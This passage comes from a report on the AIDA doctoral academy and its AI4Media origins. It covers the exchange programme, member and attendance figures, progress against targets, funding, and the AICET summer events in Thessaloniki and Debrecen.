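Besides the online series, the founders planned for some senior researchers to tour universities as "AI troubadours" and for others to meet each year for "AI mellontology", informal predictions about the near future of European AI research. AI4Media's *Report on European AI branding and excellence spreading (D9.3)* (2023) includes both activities in its scope.

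### The Junior Fellows exchange

A course or lecture gives a student little time with researchers at the host institution, so AI4Media ran a separate exchange, the Junior Fellows Program, for master's students, PhD students and early-career postdocs. Senior researchers could also take part. Each exchange involved one fellow, one sending institution and one host institution. Either institution had to be a full partner in AI4Media, and the other could be anywhere in the world.

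In-person visits lasted one to three months. Fellows could also work with the host online at any time, or combine the two. AI4Media had added the online option because the COVID-19 pandemic was preventing travel, but it also encouraged fellows to use it to extend a visit.

Unlike the courses, the exchange had a central travel budget. Under AI4Media's published rules, the sending organisation paid the fellow's salary and the host helped with matters such as housing. CERTH, AI4Media's coordinator, contributed to the cost of in-person visits. According to AI4Media (2023), this support covered part of the travel and living costs, so a fellow still needed an employer or other funds.

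To apply, an institution created a profile on AI4Media's website and looked for a partner. The two then submitted a joint application stating the aims, timing and format of the exchange, and a committee from the consortium decided on it. Fellows earned no credits under these rules. They had to submit a two-page report on their results, and AI4Media offered up to €500 towards conference travel if joint work led to a paper at a leading venue.

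AI4Media's *30 research exchanges already implemented through the Junior Fellows Program* (2022) reported 13 exchanges in person, 10 virtual and 7 mixed. Despite the title, only 11 of the 30 were complete and six had yet to start. Fourteen involved an institution outside the consortium. Only seven of the 30 applicants were women, although diversity was one of the programme's declared values.

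## What AIDA has delivered, and how it has run since the EU grants ended

AIDA had 67 members, 50 of them universities, when it launched in November 2021. AI4Media counted 73 in February 2022. Bravo and Carola (2024), in *Final report on dissemination and communication activities*, put the total at 80 in September 2024, just after AI4Media ended. These were 60 academic institutions and 20 research or industrial organisations in 27 countries.

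AIDA recruited most of its members early. It grew from 67 to 73 members in the first fifteen weeks after the launch and gained only seven more in the next two and a half years. In February 2022, AI4Media mentioned 20 new members in four months, which fits these figures only if it includes the 14 that had signed up before the launch.

### Students and registrants

AI4Media's last report to the Commission, on CORDIS, lists 160 lecturers, 243 students, 82 courses and more than 320 educational resources. Bravo and Carola give 158 lecturers and 239 students, probably because they counted on a different date. They also count 51 talks in the AI Excellence Lecture Series. That is a little over one a month since January 2021, about half the fortnightly rate that Pitas and colleagues reported at the start.

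Under the Memorandum, anyone at a member university who supervises an AIDA Student also counts as a lecturer, even if they teach no course, so the number of lecturers does not show how many people taught.

The 243 students come to about three per member, which is few for a network of this size. Students need to register with AIDA only if they want credits, so the number may reflect demand for credits more than interest in the courses. Some students may also not have understood what AIDA was. After comments at AI4Media's third review meeting, the project revised AIDA's website to clarify what the academy is, what it offers and for whom.

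Attendance was much higher, with Bravo and Carola reporting that more than 3,300 students, researchers and professionals attended the 82 courses. That is about 40 per course. AIDA Students alone would have had to take about 14 courses each to fill those places, so most attendees were probably not AIDA Students. If AIDA was already reserving semester courses for AIDA Students, everyone else attended the shorter formats.

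The attendance figures are rough, however. On 5 August 2024, AI4Media (2024) reported more than 2,000 people for over 80 courses. A month later, Bravo and Carola reported 3,300 for 82. AIDA can hardly have gained about 1,300 people in a month, so the lower number was probably out of date. It is also unclear whether someone who took three courses counts once or three times.

AIDA published its own tally in the call for courses that Efi P sent out in September 2025. Over four years it had offered 55 short courses and 44 semester courses, with more than 3,500 registrants, and 14 summer schools, with 700. That is 17 more courses than in Bravo and Carola's 2024 totals, but only about 200 more people. Bravo and Carola list summer schools among AIDA's courses, though, and if their totals include the schools, the increase was 31 courses and schools and about 900 people. Some registrants may not have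 attended.

None of these sources gives figures for how many people completed a course, how many credits their home universities recognised or what careers they went on to. AIDA should know the number of completions, because the Memorandum requires lecturers to report each one to the Coordinator. Bravo and Carola refer readers to a separate AI4Media report, D9.4, for more on the courses and exchanges. AI4Media told the Commission that AIDA helps young researchers make career links that will let them find work in the EU, but gave no numbers to support this.

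### AI4Media's targets

The table compares the educational targets in AI4Media's contract with the progress Pitas and colleagues reported after six months and with later totals. The targets cover AI4Media alone, but most of the later totals cover all of AIDA.

| Target | February 2021 | Later figure | Difference in definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25 PhD students funded by AI4Media | 6 had expressed interest | 243 AIDA Students (2024) | The total covers all members, with no split by funding |
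| More than 30 PhD students funded by others | 8 had expressed interest | Included in the 243 | As above |
| More than 100 secondments, over 35% of them between research and industry | 3 planned | 88 exchanges (2024) | Exchanges could take place online |
| 4 summer schools co-organised by AI4Media partners | 3 planned | 14 summer schools (2025) | The total covers all of AIDA |
| More than 30 new or enriched courses by AI4Media partners | 6 on offer | 82 courses (2024), 99 (2025) | The totals include other institutions' courses and existing ones |

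AI4Media very probably met its target for summer schools, since its partners had planned three for 2021 alone and described two of them as yearly. The target for courses is harder to judge because AIDA had asked universities to open courses they already taught, so the number on offer does not show how many were new or improved. The 243 students far exceed AI4Media's total target of about 55, but they came from members connected to any of the five projects or to none. AI4Media could have exceeded its target for students with outside funding and still missed the one for students it funded itself.

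The exchanges are the closest match. Pitas and colleagues set up the Junior Fellows Program partly to reach the target for secondments, and they called its online exchanges "virtual secondments". Even counting these, AI4Media fell somewhat short of its target, with 88 exchanges. If the 30 exchanges reported in 2022 were typical, about a third of the 88 took place entirely online and about 59 fellows travelled.

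AI4Media told the Commission that the programme "funded" 88 exchanges. This is probably the total, because AI4Media had included online exchanges in its 2022 count. But online exchanges needed no travel money, so if the 88 include only exchanges that received such support, the full number could have passed 100. The summary on CORDIS does not include the share of exchanges that involved industry.

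### Paying for AIDA

AIDA had no compulsory membership fee and was to rely mainly on the ICT-48 projects until the end of 2024. The Memorandum also allowed it to raise money from members, activities, other projects, donations and sponsors. AI4Media, which had maintained AIDA's website, ended on 31 August 2024.

The project and AIDA's Management Board had been looking for a replacement since the project's third year. In its last report to the Commission, AI4Media wrote that it had "ensured the sustainability of AIDA". But in September 2024, Bravo and Carola wrote that AI4Media was still exploring options, such as new grants and partnerships, and they named no source of money.

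AICET, the summer symposium and school, was one attempt to raise money. In its call for proposals for the 2025 event, AIDA told lecturers that it wanted to cover its costs and have a "healthy surplus" for AIDA's future management and activities. It asked whether they could come without financial help, and offered none to those speaking online. AIDA's *Invited Lectures, Tutorials, Short Courses, Workshops*, the event's provisional programme, describes AICET as non-profit and compares this use of a surplus to the usual practice of scientific societies.

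AIDA also had help from institutions connected to its chair, Pitas. He wrote in May 2025 that the Aristotle University and CERTH had given scholarships to cover registration fees. Cook Medical, a medical device company, was the gold sponsor. The "technical sponsors" included two Horizon Europe projects, TEMA, which Pitas coordinates, and SIMAR, where he leads his university's work. It is unclear whether they contributed money or whether the event made a surplus.

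This way of raising money probably affects what AIDA teaches. If AICET has to cover AIDA's management costs as well as its own, the organisers have a reason to look for professionals who can pay the full price, because doctoral students pay less and there are fewer of them.

### AICET in Thessaloniki and Debrecen

Pitas chaired the 2025 event at his own university. The chair for 2026 was András Hajdu, dean of informatics at the University of Debrecen in Hungary, who had been a postdoc in Thessaloniki in 2005 and 2006. The 2026 details come from the University of Debrecen's *AIDA AICET 2026*, where the organisers called the programme preliminary.

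| | AICET 2025 | AICET 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 14–18 July | 24–28 August |
| Attendance | In person or online | In person or online |
| Main lectures | 17 invited talks | 10 plenary talks |
| Other teaching | 31 seminars, short courses and special sessions | 3 NVIDIA workshops, 3 workplace courses, a hackathon and sessions of a research conference |
| Fees | Separate fees planned for the symposium and for individual tutorials and short courses | €240 in full, €200 for members of higher education, €180 for AIDA Students |

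Both events were open to more than doctoral students. In his letter, Pitas invited students, scientists, engineers, professionals from every field and the general public to Thessaloniki. EETN, the Greek AI society, repeated the invitation to "any AI enthusiast". Greece's labour ministry was a patron of the event, which offered retraining.

Pitas particularly wanted university teachers to attend. He complained that many people equate AI with large language models such as ChatGPT, and argued that even lecturers in computing departments need retraining if they have not done AI research.

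Much of the 2025 programme was nevertheless advanced. Petros Maragos gave a tutorial on tropical algebra in machine learning on 16 July, according to Athena Research Center's *Tutorial Talk at AIDA Symposium on AI/ML Cutting Edge Trends* (2025). Tropical algebra replaces addition with taking the maximum of two numbers, and multiplication with addition. Other sessions covered attacks on neural networks and ways to measure how well an AI system's decisions can be explained. Of the 42 items on AIDA's provisional list, only three were courses from the chip company NVIDIA. The list also included short courses on neuromarketing and on using ChatGPT as a learning tool.

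Pitas taught a one-day introduction to deep learning on the day before the symposium. Aristotle University of Thessaloniki's *Three Key Courses at the Symposium and Summer School on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a course for people without experience in the field. The university listed two prices for each group, probably for attending in person and online: €190 and €150 at the full rate, €140 and €90 for students, and €120 and €80 for AIDA Students.

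Five days in Debrecen cost a professional only €50 more than one day with Pitas at the higher price. In 2026 online participants paid the same as everyone else. AIDA Students paid €20 less than other people in higher education, so the discount gave them little reason to register with AIDA.

NVIDIA had a much larger part in the Debrecen programme, and Hajdu is one of the company's ambassadors. On each of the first three days, participants could attend two hours of plenary talks and six hours of an NVIDIA workshop, on subjects such as building AI agents or generating images with diffusion models. Each morning they could instead take a three-hour workplace skills course on using generative AI at work, professional communication with AI, or digital marketing. Participants could also sit industry certification exams, which cost €30 each, according to the University of Debrecen's *Call for Participation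 AIDA AICET 2026*.

The last two days of AICET overlapped with CITDS, a research conference under the name of the engineering association IEEE. AICET registrants could submit and present a paper there for another €100. Debrecen also offered credits and financial support, subject to conditions, to its own informatics PhD students who took part in AICET.

This is only partly doctoral education. A workshop on AI agents can help a PhD student whose research needs them, and presenting a paper is a normal part of research training. But a course in digital marketing is not doctoral teaching, and a certification exam tests job skills. AICET 2025 was close to a doctoral summer school that also admitted the public, while the 2026 programme looks more like professional training attached to a research conference.

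Pitas had hoped from the start that AIDA would help retrain industry's workforce, but the Memorandum's first objective was to train PhD students and postdocs. A week in August can add to that training but cannot replace semester courses with credits.

### The position in late 2026

The Memorandum was valid for five years, from 2021 to 2026, unless the General Assembly extended it. If the period began with the official launch, it ended in November 2026. AIDA does not seem to have announced an extension, and it is unclear whether the assembly voted on one. If the Memorandum has lapsed, member universities no longer have to open courses to AIDA Students. A decision to close AIDA would take effect only after six months, to let students finish their courses. The Memorandum, as Pitas and colleagues reproduce it, sets no similar period if it expires.

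Elections for the Coordinator and the Management Board were due around the end of 2025, but their outcome is also unclear. The Aristotle University may well have stayed on as Coordinator, since Aristotle Forum still lists Pitas, the university's representative, as chair. The University of Debrecen also named the Aristotle University as the issuer of certificates for AICET 2026. However, the organisers seem to have copied the certificate conditions from the previous year, because they mention an AI hardware course that was on the 2025 programme but isn't on the 2026 schedule.

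AIDA kept working for a time after the grants ended. On 17 September 2025, Pitas and Stefano Berretti signed the call for courses for the semester that had officially begun on the 1st. On 24 October, *Join the new AIDA online short course* (Patmanidou, 2025) advertised a one-day online introduction to deep learning, which László Kovács of the University of Debrecen was due to teach on 27 October with NVIDIA's material. The lecture series was still active in December.

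AICET 2026 is the latest event with a known date. Which courses AIDA is running in late 2026, if any, is unclear.
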